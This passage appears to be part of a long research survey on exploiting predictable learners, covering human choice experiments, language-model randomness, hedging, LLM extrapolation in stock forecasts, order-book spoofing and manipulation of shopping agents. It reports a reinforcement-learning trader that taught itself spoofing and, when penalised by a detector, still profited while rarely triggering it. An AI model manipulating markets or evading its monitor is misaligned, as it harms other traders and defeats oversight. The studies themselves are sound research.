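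Simulations against the model indicate how the adversary did this. It placed rewards on the target when the person was likely to choose it, and used up the other square's rewards when the person was unlikely to see them. Once the person preferred the target, occasional rewards maintained that preference, so the adversary could save some for later. If the person strayed to the other square, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often.

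These tactics exploit the sensible habit of repeating choices that have been rewarded. Most environments do not change in response to what a person is about to do, so the rewards a person finds are a fair guide to the rewards available. In this experiment they were not, because the adversary chose what to reveal according to its prediction of the person's next choice. The 70% measures control over people's choices, not lost money. Always picking the same square would have earned exactly 25 rewards, the same as the average from tossing a coin.

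In the second task, people saw 350 shapes, pressed a key for the 90% that were "go" signals and held back for the rest. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes, and it set that order without seeing how each person responded. The 139 people who saw its sequences made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 for people who saw random sequences. That is 23% more, but only about two extra errors in 350 trials.

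The third was a ten-round investment game. In each round, the person received 20 units and could send some to a partner. The experimenter tripled the amount sent, and the partner decided how much to return. The researchers fitted their model to 232 people and used it to train two adversaries to play the partner. One aimed to earn as much as possible, and the other aimed for equal earnings. The first began by repaying generously, then cut its repayments and returned nothing in the last round. It played 209 people and earned significantly more than the second, which played 155 people and significantly narrowed the gap between the two sides' earnings.

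An adversary needs an accurate model of the learner it is trying to influence. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a simple algorithm that adjusts its estimate of each option's value after every reward. It produced a 73.4% preference for the target option in Q-learning, but only 58.1% in the model of people. The adversary trained on people produced 55.2% in Q-learning. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* reports a similar pattern in simulations with reward schedules fixed in advance. A schedule optimized for the right model produced a 64% preference, compared with 53% for one optimized for the wrong model and 55% for one based on intuition. A learner's rule is easier to exploit if many others share it, because the adversary can study them first.

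### Are language models predictable?

Copies of the same language model share a rule for choosing moves. A model could in principle randomize its moves, because it draws each word, or part of a word, at random from a weighted list, but in practice the weights often strongly favor some moves over others.

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, had versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 play rock-paper-scissors against a program that read the model's move probabilities and countered the most likely move. Choosing each move with equal probability would have won as often as it lost. The larger base model, trained only to predict text, won 34% of rounds and lost 49%. Meta's version, which was trained further to follow instructions, won 17% and lost 67%. Every version trained further in this way did worse than the base model of the same size. These results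 are close to the worst case, since a real opponent would have to infer the probabilities from past moves.

Newer models have done better against opponents that learn only from past moves. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026), people and OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B won less often than random play would against the two hardest adaptive programs, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5.1 did slightly better than random play.

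Unequal prizes make randomizing less tempting. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) tested six models on a version of matching pennies. In one game, the matcher earned $800 for matching on one side, called Top, $200 for matching on the other and $100 for a mismatch. The opponent earned $200 for a mismatch and $100 for a match. A matcher who always plays Top earns only $100 from an opponent who expects it. In equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, the matcher still plays each side half the time because the opponent's prizes are the same on both sides. The matcher then earns $187.50 on average.

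When the prize for Top was this large, all six models chose it in at least 95% of replies, as did 96% of people in an earlier experiment. Choosing the larger prize is a good rule when nobody is predicting the choice. Some models had worked out the right answer. In all 16 replies that Foster sampled from Google's Gemma 4, the model computed the equilibrium but still argued for a single choice.

The models also had trouble randomizing when the instructions gave the probabilities. In a separate task, Foster told them to choose each of two letters with probability one half and showed them their earlier choices. Five of the six switched letters 80% to 99% of the time. People asked to invent coin tosses also switch too often, but only about 60% of the time. An opponent who always predicted a switch would have been right at least 80% of the time against any of these five models.

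Foster measured how much an opponent could gain from these habits by using half of each model's replies to choose the opponent's best move and the other half to calculate the opponent's winnings. The opponent earned between 16% and 56% more than in equilibrium. When the models could request random numbers, the gain fell to between 4% and 14% for four of them and was indistinguishable from zero for Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. Gemma 4 requested a number in 98% of decisions when the matcher's two winning prizes were equal, but in only 7% when one was larger. These were one-off games, so they do not show how quickly an opponent could learn the habits during play. Foster also did not test the strongest models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

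A model can also generate its own random numbers. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) describes a prompt that has a model write an arbitrary string of characters and convert it into a move, for instance by adding the character codes and taking the remainder after division by three. Against ten strong rock-paper-scissors programs, a model using this method averaged a score near zero. It scored worse when simply told to choose at random, and lost consistently when left to choose freely.

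### What hedging buys

A player who follows a fixed rule can exploit streaks in the opponent's play but becomes predictable. Choosing every move with equal probability prevents this but gains nothing from streaks. Hedging, a method from online learning theory, gives most of the benefits of both. It keeps several rules and picks one at random each round, giving more weight to rules that have done better so far.

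The forager could use two rules, "repeat" and "switch", each with a starting weight of 1. Each round, it picks a rule at random, with probability equal to that rule's share of the total weight. It then multiplies the weight of each rule that predicted wrongly by e^(−η), whether or not it followed that rule. Here η is a small positive number, and for N rules and T rounds, a good choice is η = √(8 ln N / T). With two rules and 1,000 rounds, η is about 0.074, and each mistake cuts a rule's weight by about 7%.

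The standard guarantee is

expected mistakes ≤ mistakes of the best rule + √((T ln N)/2).

The proof tracks the total weight W, which starts at N. If the hedger has probability m of being wrong in a round, that round multiplies W by at most exp(−ηm + η²/8), by an inequality due to Wassily Hoeffding. After T rounds, W is therefore at most N exp(−ηM + η²T/8), where M is the hedger's expected number of mistakes. But W is also at least the weight of the best rule, which is exp(−ηB) if that rule made B mistakes. Combining the two limits gives

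M ≤ B + (ln N)/η + ηT/8,

and with the chosen η, the last two terms add up to √((T ln N)/2).

With two rules and 1,000 rounds, the hedger makes at most about 19 more mistakes than the better rule. In a clumpy wood with r = 0.4, "repeat" makes about 300 mistakes, so the hedger makes at most about 319 and is at least 68% accurate. Against an opponent, the better rule makes at most 500 mistakes, because "repeat" and "switch" are never wrong in the same round. The hedger therefore makes at most about 519 mistakes on average, for an accuracy of about 48%, even if the opponent knows the method and the current weights. However, an opponent that sees the random draw could win every round.

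| Environment | Always repeat | Toss a coin | Hedge (guaranteed over 1,000 rounds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clumpy (r = 0.4) | 70% | 50% | 68% |
| Alternating (r = −0.4) | 30% | 50% | 68% |
| Opponent who knows the method | 0% | 50% | 48% |

The fixed rule beat guessing only if clumpy rounds made up more than 71% of the total. The hedger can never fall more than two percentage points behind guessing over the 1,000 rounds, however the rounds are mixed.

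This guarantee covers only the total over all rounds, so the forager can still do badly for a long stretch. Suppose the forager spends 300 rounds in the clumpy wood before the opponent takes over. "Repeat" will have about 120 more successes than "switch", and the forager will keep following it while the opponent makes it fail. In the next 120 rounds, the forager will be right about nine times. That is tolerable if every round matters equally, but the opponent may have waited for rounds with higher stakes. The extra loss allowed by the guarantee grows in proportion to the largest stake, so hedging offers little protection when one mistake could be ruinous.

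It also needs many rounds. Over ten rounds, the length of the investment game, the extra error is nearly two mistakes, or 19 percentage points. Feedback must also be quick and complete. In matching pennies, a player who sees the opponent's coin can tell how both rules would have done. In Dezfouli and colleagues' first task, people learned only about the square they chose, so they could not have scored the alternative directly. If results arrive late, an opponent can keep exploiting the old weights.

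Hedging over more rules is more flexible and adds only a modest number of mistakes. There are 256 ways to assign "repeat" or "switch" to Hagelbarger's eight situations, and hedging over all of them for 1,000 rounds leads to at most 53 more mistakes than the best of them makes. But a hedger with one rule for every possible sequence of 1,000 outcomes would be guaranteed only to make at most 589 mistakes, which is worse than guessing, even though one of its rules would be perfect. As with no free lunch, someone has to decide in advance which patterns are worth considering. *Online MindReader Game Utilizing Weighted Hedging Trees* describes a web version of matching pennies in which the predictor also uses hedging.

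A rule's past success can also be misleading when the opponent reacts to its use. *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent* (2026) examines a rock-paper-scissors program that counts how often a player repeats their last move, switches to the move that beats it (paper after rock) or switches to the move it beats (scissors after rock). The program then counters the most frequent of these three choices. Each time the player uses one of these rules, that rule's chance of winning the next round stays the same or falls. The hedging guarantee compares the player's results with what each rule would have scored against the moves the opponent actually made. A rule may have a good record because the player rarely used it, and it may start to fail as the player relies on it more.

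## Forecasting stock returns: people and language models

Patterns in a competitive environment weaken as more people use them, and in a stock market this happens through prices. Suppose traders can tell that a share costing $100 today will probably cost $110 next week. They will buy it until the price is close to $110, so the rise happens today and next week's return, the percentage change in price, is about zero. This happens because a price depends on what people expect, whereas the bushes in a wood stay clumped however many foragers know about the pattern, even if they strip the bushes.

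In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016), R. David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff examined 97 characteristics that published studies had linked to later stock returns. For each one, they tracked the profit from buying shares with high predicted returns and selling shares with low predicted returns. Profits were 26% lower than in the original data during the period between the end of that data and the study's publication, and 58% lower after publication. The 26% drop may reflect luck in the original data. McLean and Pontiff attribute the other 32 percentage points to investors who learned about the predictor from the research. Profits fell less for predictors concentrated in shares that are costly or risky to trade, which is consistent with trading weakening the predictors.

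Shares that beat others over the past week or month tend to do slightly worse over the next, a well-known pattern called short-term reversal. Two studies documented it in 1990, and *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) still finds traces of it in 2016 and 2017. A common explanation is that investors in a hurry to sell push a price too low, and it then recovers. Someone who expects recent returns to continue will be wrong slightly more often than right. But the effect is small, and in Chen and colleagues' data, 12 weeks of past returns explained only about 1% of the variation in the next week's.

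### What people expect

Forcerank was a website where players competed each week to rank ten shares by how well they would do over the following week. Zhi Da, Xing Huang and Lawrence Jin found in 2021 that players favoured shares that had just risen. Chen and colleagues confirmed this in 1,283 contests with 1,757 players. Players ranked a share about 1.3 places higher when its latest weekly return was 10 percentage points higher. The same difference in the return one week earlier went with a rank only 0.2 places higher. Losses affected the rankings more than gains did.

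Surveys show a similar tendency for the whole market. Members of the American Association of Individual Investors are more likely to expect the market to rise over the next six months when it has just risen. From 1987 to 2024, past monthly returns on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, had no reliable relation to its return over the following six months.

Forcerank players and survey members could also read the news, so their forecasts do not show exactly what they made of past returns. In *Overreaction in Expectations* (2023), Hassan Afrouzi and colleagues avoided this problem by generating the numbers themselves. They used a first-order autoregressive process, or AR(1), in which

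next value = ρ × latest value + a random shock.

ρ is the persistence of the series. When ρ is below 1, it equals the autocorrelation r. Suppose the latest value is 30 and the long-run average is 0. If ρ is 0.6, the best forecast is 18 for the next value and 10.8 for the one after. If ρ is 0, the latest value is irrelevant and the best forecast is always 0. If ρ is 1, the series is a random walk and the best forecast is 30.

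Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) describe the main experiment in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*. About 207 people recruited online each saw a graph of 40 past values, with ρ between 0 and 1, and then made forecasts over 40 rounds. They overreacted to the latest value, most when ρ was 0 and least when it was 1. For example, if ρ is 0.2, the best forecast after a value of 30 is 6. Someone who forecasts 15 is behaving as if ρ were 0.5.

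People may start with a prior that series are moderately persistent, which would mislead them most when there is no persistence. Afrouzi and colleagues propose that looking back over past values takes effort, so people rely too much on the latest one. An earlier experiment on forecasting demand for a product favours the first explanation. According to *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), participants gave the latest surprise a weight of 0.59 in a stable market, where the right weight was zero, and 0.89 in an unstable one, where the right weight was 0.94. Overreliance on the latest value would not explain why they gave it too little weight in the unstable market. Language models made the same two errors in this task but reacted less than people in both markets.

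### GPT-4o in the ranking contests

Chen and colleagues also had GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, rank the shares in all 1,283 contests. They gave it the ten shares' returns for the past 12 weeks without names or dates, so that it could not draw on memorized prices. It extrapolated more strongly than the players. A latest weekly return 10 points higher moved a share up 3.9 places, three times the effect on people's rankings, while the same difference a week earlier moved it up 0.3 places. When the researchers compared ranks instead of returns, GPT-4o's forecast was almost a copy of the latest week's ranking. A share that had finished one place higher that week came 0.91 places higher in GPT-4o's forecast, compared with 0.30 places higher in people's forecasts.

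In these contests, the latest week's return had no reliable relation to the next week's. The reversals came from the three weeks before it. GPT-4o's main mistake was therefore to rely on an uninformative number, which does less harm than relying on a misleading one. The extrapolating part of its forecasts was still associated with lower returns, by about 0.01% a day for each place in the ranking. This result was borderline with 12 weeks of data and somewhat firmer with 24, and it appeared only after the researchers adjusted for company size and other characteristics.

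Chen and colleagues set up new contests with returns from 2024, after GPT-4o's training data ended. The model weighted the latest week about as heavily as in contests from 2023, so memory of the period does not explain the extrapolation. It also extrapolated from price charts, although less strongly.

In another task, GPT-4o was given 12 months of S&P 500 returns and predicted whether the market would rise, fall or stay the same over the next six months. The latest month influenced its predictions most. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o1-preview extrapolated in much the same way, and their answers correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.67 to 0.74.

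In this market task, asking GPT-4o to think step by step barely changed the weight it put on the latest month, and asking it to avoid human biases slightly increased that weight. The best prompt tested cut the weight by about 30%. It explained that investors tend to extrapolate and that their expectations predict returns poorly, and it told the model to consider whether the recent pattern might reverse. The model could already describe extrapolation bias and summarize the evidence on reversals when asked, but this knowledge had little effect on its forecasts.

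Finally, Chen and colleagues replaced the real market returns with simulated ones, whose autocorrelation ranged from −0.9 to 0.9. An extra percentage point in the latest month should change the expected total for the next six months by

r + r² + r³ + r⁴ + r⁵ + r⁶ points.

This is about −0.2 at r = −0.9, zero at r = 0 and 4.2 at r = 0.9. A good forecaster would therefore respond strongly to the latest month of a trending series, but hardly at all, or slightly in the opposite direction, to the latest month of an alternating one. GPT-4o's weights on the latest month were 5.9, 6.4 and 6.6 respectively, on a scale where the real market had produced 9.2. Twelve values are too few to distinguish r = −0.3 from r = 0.3 with any confidence, but a series at r = −0.9 changes direction almost every month, and GPT-4o still treated it much like a long trend.

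### Do other models do better?

Language models don't always extrapolate, and some larger models from the same period forecast simple series well. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) repeated Afrouzi's experiment with six models that could read graphs. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro made forecasts close to those implied by the true persistence of the series. Forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which Bini and colleagues class as smaller models, implied more persistence than the series had, especially when ρ was low.

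The larger models did worse in two variations. When the prompt correctly described the series as an AR(1) process, they overestimated its persistence, although this information should have helped. They also seemed to overestimate persistence when forecasting five steps ahead, but the calculation may exaggerate this error. The best five-step forecast multiplies the latest value by ρ⁵, so Bini and colleagues took a fifth root to estimate each model's implied persistence. If ρ is 0 and a model gives the latest value a weight of just 1%, its implied persistence is 0.4, even though its forecast after a value of 30 would be 0.3 instead of 0.

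Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on a related task in *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* They gave GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5 and the Chinese model GLM-5.3 access to prices, market indicators and news. The models made 396 forecasts for S&P 500 shares, dated from May 2025 to June 2026. They predicted gains about 70% of the time, but only 51% of the returns were positive. GPT-4o had also been too optimistic, forecasting an average return of 2.0% a month for a sample of shares that went on to return 1.1%.

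Optimism and extrapolation are different errors, and Guo and colleagues did not measure how much weight the newer models gave to past returns. Their choice of tasks would also have made extrapolation look less harmful. They kept cases in which the information available at the time supported what happened next, so following a trend often worked. On tasks from the latest period, a simple trend-following rule scored 42.5 out of 100, higher than all three models. Its score fell to 28.3 when they included the cases they had screened out.

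The 2026 models can also make the opposite error and expect change where the recent past shows none. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) had models continue the score curves of machine-learning runs. On flat stretches where no improvement followed, GPT-5.6 Sol forecast an improvement in 81% of its answers and Claude Opus 5 in 85%. The models may have relied on knowing that such runs usually improve. None of these results settles whether the newest models still give too much weight to recent stock returns.

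### Retraining a model

Gao and colleagues tried to remove extrapolation by fine-tuning a model, or training it further on examples of the desired behaviour. They used Qwen3-32B, an Alibaba model with 32 billion public weights. They fine-tuned it with low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, usually less than 1% of the total. The whole procedure cost a few hundred dollars.

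Gao and colleagues began with AR(1) series, for which the best forecast is known exactly. Before fine-tuning, Qwen overreacted at every level of persistence, most strongly at ρ = 0, as people had. Telling the model it was a sophisticated rational investor did not help, and warning it about extrapolation helped only partly. They then trained it on about 30,000 examples paired with the best forecasts. On new series, overreaction was no longer statistically detectable.

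The change is visible in the spread of the forecasts. The table gives spread as the standard deviation, which measures how far values typically fall from their average. The figures for the series and the best forecasts come from the AR(1) formula, and Gao and colleagues measured those for Qwen.

| Persistence (ρ) | Spread of the series | Spread of the best forecasts | Qwen before fine-tuning | Qwen after fine-tuning |
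|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 0 | 18.9 | 4.0 |
| 0.2 | 20.4 | 4.1 | 21.1 | 6.1 |
| 0.4 | 21.8 | 8.7 | 21.3 | 9.5 |
| 0.6 | 25.0 | 15.0 | 24.9 | 14.8 |
| 0.8 | 33.3 | 26.7 | 34.5 | 25.9 |

Before fine-tuning, the forecasts varied about as much as the series itself, as they would if the model mostly repeated the latest value. Afterwards, their spread was close to ideal. The wording of the task may have contributed to the original error, because Gao and colleagues asked for the change from the latest value. A model that answered "zero" for lack of a better forecast would appear to predict perfect persistence.

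Fine-tuning worked less well for forecasts two steps ahead. At ρ = 0, the best forecast is always 0, but the fine-tuned model's two-step forecasts averaged 6 and had a spread of 12. This also makes the test for overreaction, which checks whether forecasts raised from one round to the next tend to be too high, less convincing. Scatter in the earlier, two-step forecast can hide that tendency. The spread of the one-step forecasts is better evidence that the model improved.

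Gao and colleagues then gave Qwen the past 12 monthly returns of real S&P 500 shares, again without names or dates, and asked it to forecast the next month's return. In tests covering 2016 to 2024, a latest monthly return 10 percentage points higher raised the original model's forecast by 3.9 points (a coefficient of 0.394). The actual return the next month was about 0.5 points lower (−0.048), though this estimate is uncertain. Warning the model about extrapolation reduced its coefficient to 0.234, while telling it to be a rational investor raised it to 0.430.

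Nobody knows the best forecast for a real share, so the researchers trained the model on the returns that followed, using data from 2001 to 2011. They used data from 2012 to 2015 to decide when to stop training. The coefficient fell to −0.120. The fine-tuned model now predicted reversals, but they were about two and a half times as large as those that occurred. Its forecasts still had a weak positive relation to actual returns, whereas the original model's had a weak negative one.

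Fine-tuning also made the forecasts too optimistic. The original model's average forecast was 1.1% a month, the same as the average return. The fine-tuned model's was 2.9%, which would compound to about 41% a year. If the error is the same for every share, it doesn't affect how they rank against one another, but it could still lead an investor to put too much money into shares.

### Where the extrapolation comes from

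The returns in all of these tests came from ordinary trading or a random-number generator, and nobody chose them to exploit a model. Deliberate attempts to mislead traders are a separate problem.

Chen and colleagues suggest that language models learn extrapolation from their training text, which includes a great deal of commentary by people who extrapolate. GPT-4o mostly explained its market forecasts by citing upward momentum in recent months, which fits this idea. But the model could have reached those forecasts in some other way and still produced fluent market commentary to explain them.

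Other results suggest a more general tendency to extrapolate. When Chen and colleagues relabelled the same stock returns as changes in companies' cash flows, GPT-4o's rankings hardly changed. The word "returns" alone therefore can't explain the rankings, although people probably extrapolate when they write about cash flows too. Qwen's errors on AR(1) series are stronger evidence, because those series were abstract numbers with no financial context. Either model could have learned to predict that numbers in general stay near their latest value, which is true of many quantities people write about, such as populations and temperatures.

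GPT-4o also differed from people in ways we would not expect if it simply copied them. Its rankings responded more to recent gains than to recent losses, while people's responded more to losses. Its forecasts were more optimistic when it saw charts of returns than when it saw charts of prices, whereas an earlier study found the opposite in people.

The contests themselves may have encouraged extrapolation. GPT-4o had to rank ten shares using numbers that were almost useless for predicting the next week, and it could not decline. Sorting the shares by their latest return is an obvious way to produce an answer, and would explain why its forecast nearly copied the previous week's ranking. Having to rank shares would not explain Qwen's stock forecasts, because Qwen could have given similar figures for every share.

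Successful fine-tuning doesn't show where the behaviour came from either. Additional training could change it whether it came from financial commentary, from other sequences of numbers or from the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Gao and colleagues suspect both the original text and the later training. Researchers could test the role of financial text by training otherwise identical models with and without it, then comparing their forecasts of unlabelled series. If both extrapolated equally, financial commentary could not be the main cause.

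### Would the repair last?

Fine-tuning can correct a prior when the right answer is known and stays the same, as it does for an AR(1) process. In the stock market, the fine-tuned model learned from one decade and cannot adjust to a change in the pattern unless someone retrains it. Gao and colleagues did not test it in a period without reversals, but their coefficients allow a rough estimate of its errors in such a period. If a share did 10 points better than others last month, the original model raises its forecast by 3.9 points in response, while the fine-tuned model lowers it by 1.2. The table compares the resulting errors with those of a forecaster who ignores last month's return.

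| Average effect on next month's return | Original model's error | Fine-tuned model's error | Error if last month is ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 points (as in 2016–2024) | 4.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| None (reversals stop) | 3.9 | 1.2 | 0 |
| +1.4 points (mild trends) | 2.5 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| +3 points (strong trends) | 0.9 | 4.2 | 3.0 |

If reversals stopped, the fine-tuned model would still be more accurate than the original, unless returns began to trend with an effect of more than about 1.4 points. But even in the years when reversals occurred, ignoring the latest month would have been slightly more accurate than using either model, because fine-tuning overcorrected. This calculation leaves out the earlier months, to which the fine-tuned model also gave negative weights.

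The overshoot may have arisen because reversals were stronger in 2001–2011 than in 2016–2024, as one would expect from McLean and Pontiff's findings, given that the pattern was published in 1990. But Gao and colleagues report the actual size of reversals only for the later period, so the training method could equally be the cause. Retraining on more recent data would help if reversals have weakened, but might not if the training method is responsible.

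If many investors traded on the repaired model's forecasts, they could weaken the pattern it relies on. They would buy last month's losers and sell last month's winners. Their trades would push the losers' prices up straight away, leaving less of a recovery for the following month. The model would keep forecasting reversals of the old size until someone retrained it, and competing investors could retrain their own models on the same prices.

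## Markets with manipulators: false orders and automated shoppers

Some stock traders mislead others because a false impression of demand can move a price. Sellers and shopping platforms have similar reasons to influence software that buys things for people. The targets rely on assumptions that usually work. Traders assume that someone who offers to buy wants to buy, and shopping software often treats the first acceptable offer as good enough.

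### What an order book reveals

An exchange lists the unaccepted offers to buy and sell each share in an order book. *Get Real* (Vyetrenko, Byrd and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two types of order. A market order trades immediately at the best price available. A limit order to buy sets the most a trader will pay and stays in the book if no seller accepts that price. The highest offer to buy in the book is the best bid, and the lowest offer to sell is the best ask.

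Waiting orders carry information because a trader who offers $100 may have to pay it. Each trader also knows something different about what the share is worth, so the book as a whole can reveal more than any of them knows alone. A common summary is the imbalance between the number of shares wanted at the best bid (B) and the number on offer at the best ask (A):

imbalance = (B − A)/(B + A).

If buyers want 300 shares and sellers offer 100, the imbalance is 0.5, and the next price change is more likely to be a rise.

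A spoofer places orders that they intend to cancel before anyone accepts them. To push a price up, the spoofer places large buy orders just below the best bid, where sellers will accept other orders first. Traders who see the apparent demand raise their own bids. The spoofer then sells to them and cancels the false orders. American law forbids this, and *Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) reports that the regulator for futures markets resolved 16 cases in 2020, one with a $920 million settlement. Proving intent is difficult because honest traders cancel orders too. *Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (Wang, Hoang and colleagues, 2021) cites a study that found traders cancelled 95% of limit orders on NASDAQ and the median order lasted less than a second.

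### How a false order changes a bid

Wang and colleagues simulated markets with 28 or 65 traders and one spoofer. The share's underlying value drifted over time, and each trader saw it only approximately. Some traders set their prices from their own estimate alone. Others, the learners, also used the order book to estimate the chance that a bid at a given price would succeed:

chance = S/(S + F).

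S counts sellers' offers and recent successful bids at that price or lower. F counts failed bids at that price or higher. A learner then chooses the price with the highest expected profit, which is the chance of success multiplied by the difference between the share's value to the learner and the price.

Suppose a learner values the share at $101 and the best bid is $100. For a bid of $99, S is 6 and F is 4, so the chance of a trade is 6/10, or 60%, and the expected profit is $1.20. For a bid of $100, the chance is 80% and the expected profit is $0.80, so the learner bids $99. Now a spoofer adds orders for 200 shares at $99. Wang and colleagues count a recent unfilled order as a fraction of a failure, so suppose each of the 200 counts as a tenth. F rises from 4 to 24, the chance at $99 falls to 6/30, or 20%, and the expected profit falls to $0.40. The estimate for $100 doesn't change, because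 a failed bid at $99 is no evidence about a higher one, so the learner now bids $100.

The learner's reasoning is sound if the orders are genuine, because 200 unfilled bids at $99 would mean that $99 is probably too low. The spoofer can't alter the learner's calculation directly and can influence it only by placing orders that the exchange accepts. Wang and colleagues compare this constraint with the one on attacks against malware detectors, where the altered program must still run.

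### Is the book still worth reading?

Traders in the simulation could choose whether to learn from the order book. Wang and colleagues looked for equilibria, or stable sets of choices, without a spoofer and then with one. They measured the total gains from trade, which arise when a share passes to someone who values it more. The table covers the five 28-trader markets in which some traders learned at every equilibrium found. It shows the gains as a percentage of the maximum the traders could have achieved together, calculated from the published averages, with the proportion of traders who learned in brackets.

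| Changes in the share's value | Traders' own information | No spoofer | Spoofer | Nobody may learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Good | 99.0–99.2% (88–98%) | 98.3% (78%) | 92.1% |
| Small | Fair | 98.9% (100%) | 98.1% (91%) | 92.0% |
| Small | Poor | 99.3% (100%) | 98.6% (87%) | 99.0% |
| Medium | Poor | 99.3% (100%) | 98.5% (81%) | 91.1% or 95.3% |
| Large | Poor | 99.3% (87%) | 97.9% (97%) | 97.1% |

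The spoofer reduced the gains by about one percentage point, while a ban on learning would have reduced them by up to eight. Most traders kept learning even when they knew a spoofer might be present. An inference that an opponent can exploit may therefore still be worth keeping if the opponent can distort it only a little and the alternative is to ignore useful evidence.

The benefit of learning varies, however. In the third row, traders did about as well without it. The published strategies suggest that the benefit depends on how much profit traders demanded from each trade. Where a ban on learning did the most harm, nearly all the traders had come to demand a large profit, and so missed many trades. The ban did little harm where they accepted smaller profits.

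Spoofing also drove learners out of some markets. In a 65-trader market with large changes in value and moderately good information, about a third of traders learned from the order book before the spoofer arrived. Wang and colleagues found no equilibrium with learners afterwards, though their search could have missed one. The gains from trade fell by about 5%. The loss of learning did more harm in that market than false beliefs did in others.

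When Wang and colleagues kept everyone's strategy fixed and added a spoofer, the learners in the 28-trader markets lost a combined 184 units on average, about 1% of all gains. Traders who ignored the order book gained 19, partly by selling to learners who overpaid. The spoofer made no trades in these runs, so nobody received the other 165, which were lost because shares ended up with traders who valued them less. In separate runs, the spoofer bought one share and resold it. Its average profit was 206.1 with false orders and 201.8 without, so spoofing earned it far less than the learners lost. A spoofer who traded more shares could earn more, but the gain also depends on the number of other traders. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that spoofing is much less profitable, and less harmful to others, in markets with plenty of genuine orders.

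Exchanges and traders can both make spoofing harder. Wang and colleagues tested an exchange that hides the best bid and ask, which forces the spoofer to place false orders further from the current price. In a market with small changes in value and poor information, average gains were about 42,225 with an open book and no spoofing, and 41,793 when a trader chose to spoof. Hiding one price level made spoofing unprofitable and raised gains to 41,948, recovering about a third of the loss. The rest of the loss remained because the exchange hid honest orders too. Traders can instead ignore orders at the price level where spoofers usually place them. This did little harm to learners in honest markets, but a spoofer who knows about it can move to another level.

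### A program that learned to spoof

Byrd's simulation included 1,000 traders who ignored the order book and ten fast traders who used it to predict the next price change. Byrd added a program that learned by trial and error, with profit as its only goal. It could buy, sell, bid slightly below the current price and cancel orders. Nobody gave it an example of spoofing, but it learned to buy shares, place bids it would not honour and sell when the price rose. With one order size, it made about $121,000 a day, compared with about $400 for a version that could not place or cancel waiting orders. The fast traders' average loss rose from about $1,800 a day to about $547,000.

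These losses are far larger than in Wang and colleagues' markets, partly because Byrd's fast traders followed a fixed rule and could not stop reading the order book. Most had little reason to read it, since they lost money on average even without a spoofer, although the one with the fastest connection made about $2,000 a day. Byrd also trained versions of the program with a detector that discouraged sequences of orders resembling spoofing. These versions made about $20,000 a day and rarely triggered the detector. But Byrd used the same detector for training and evaluation, so any spoofing it could not recognize would have gone unnoticed.

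Real order books offer similar opportunities. Fabre and Challet (2025), in *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, trained a neural network on Bitcoin and Ether orders from the exchange Coinbase to predict price changes over the next second. They then calculated that a spoofer could have expected to profit from 31% of the large orders. This figure measures the opportunity for spoofing, not how often it happened, since an honest buyer could have placed the same orders. They also found that an order's effect depends on its distance from the current price. The simple imbalance formula ignores this distance because it counts only orders at the best prices, where spoofers seldom place theirs because someone might accept them.

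### Shopping on a platform with its own interests

Language-model agents are programs that use a language model to take actions, such as searching a shop's website and placing an order. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tested recent agents in nine simulated online marketplaces on 52 shopping tasks, each with about 70 products. Only one product met all the customer's requirements and was best on every stated preference. In half the trials, the marketplace promoted other products with eight common commercial techniques, including paid placement, biased ranking, late fees and messages about scarcity. Agents from five model families bought the best product 78.6% of the time without these techniques and 17.3% of the time with them. The success rate of the most robust agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at a low reasoning setting, fell from 91.0% to 53.8%.

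Most of the harm came from techniques that controlled what the agent saw first. On the general retail site, GPT-5.6 Sol always found the best product when the techniques were off. Used alone, paid placement reduced its success rate to 63.3%, biased ranking to 75.0%, and fees revealed late to 83.3%. The other five techniques, including scarcity messages and trust badges, each reduced it by at most ten percentage points.

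A larger version had 2,112 products on 88 pages of results. With more reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol bought the best product in 90% of the neutral trials but in none of the 50 trials with promotion. In all 50, it stopped on the first page and bought something acceptable. It can't have inspected most of the catalogue in the neutral trials either, so it must have relied on the site's ranking or sorting tools to find good products. Relying on those tools saves a lot of work when the site's interests match the customer's.

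Li and colleagues distinguish this from an attack, because a platform that sells prominent positions is working as its owner intended. The promoted products were also chosen at random, excluding the best one, rather than for their effect on a particular model. The marketplace is therefore competitive, but it would become adversarial if the platform studied the agents and arranged its pages to exploit their mistakes, which it could easily do. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) gave 28 models identical hotel-booking tasks and found that the average nightly price of the hotels they chose ranged from $247 to $393, depending on the model. A platform that knew which model was shopping could adjust its prices and rankings accordingly.

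### The first offer

Li and colleagues' agents chose from web pages, whereas Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) studied a market with agents on both sides in *Magentic Marketplace*. In the larger version, 100 customer agents dealt with 300 business agents representing Mexican restaurants or building contractors. Each customer agent received a request for particular items and features, such as live music, and could search for businesses, message them, receive offers and pay.

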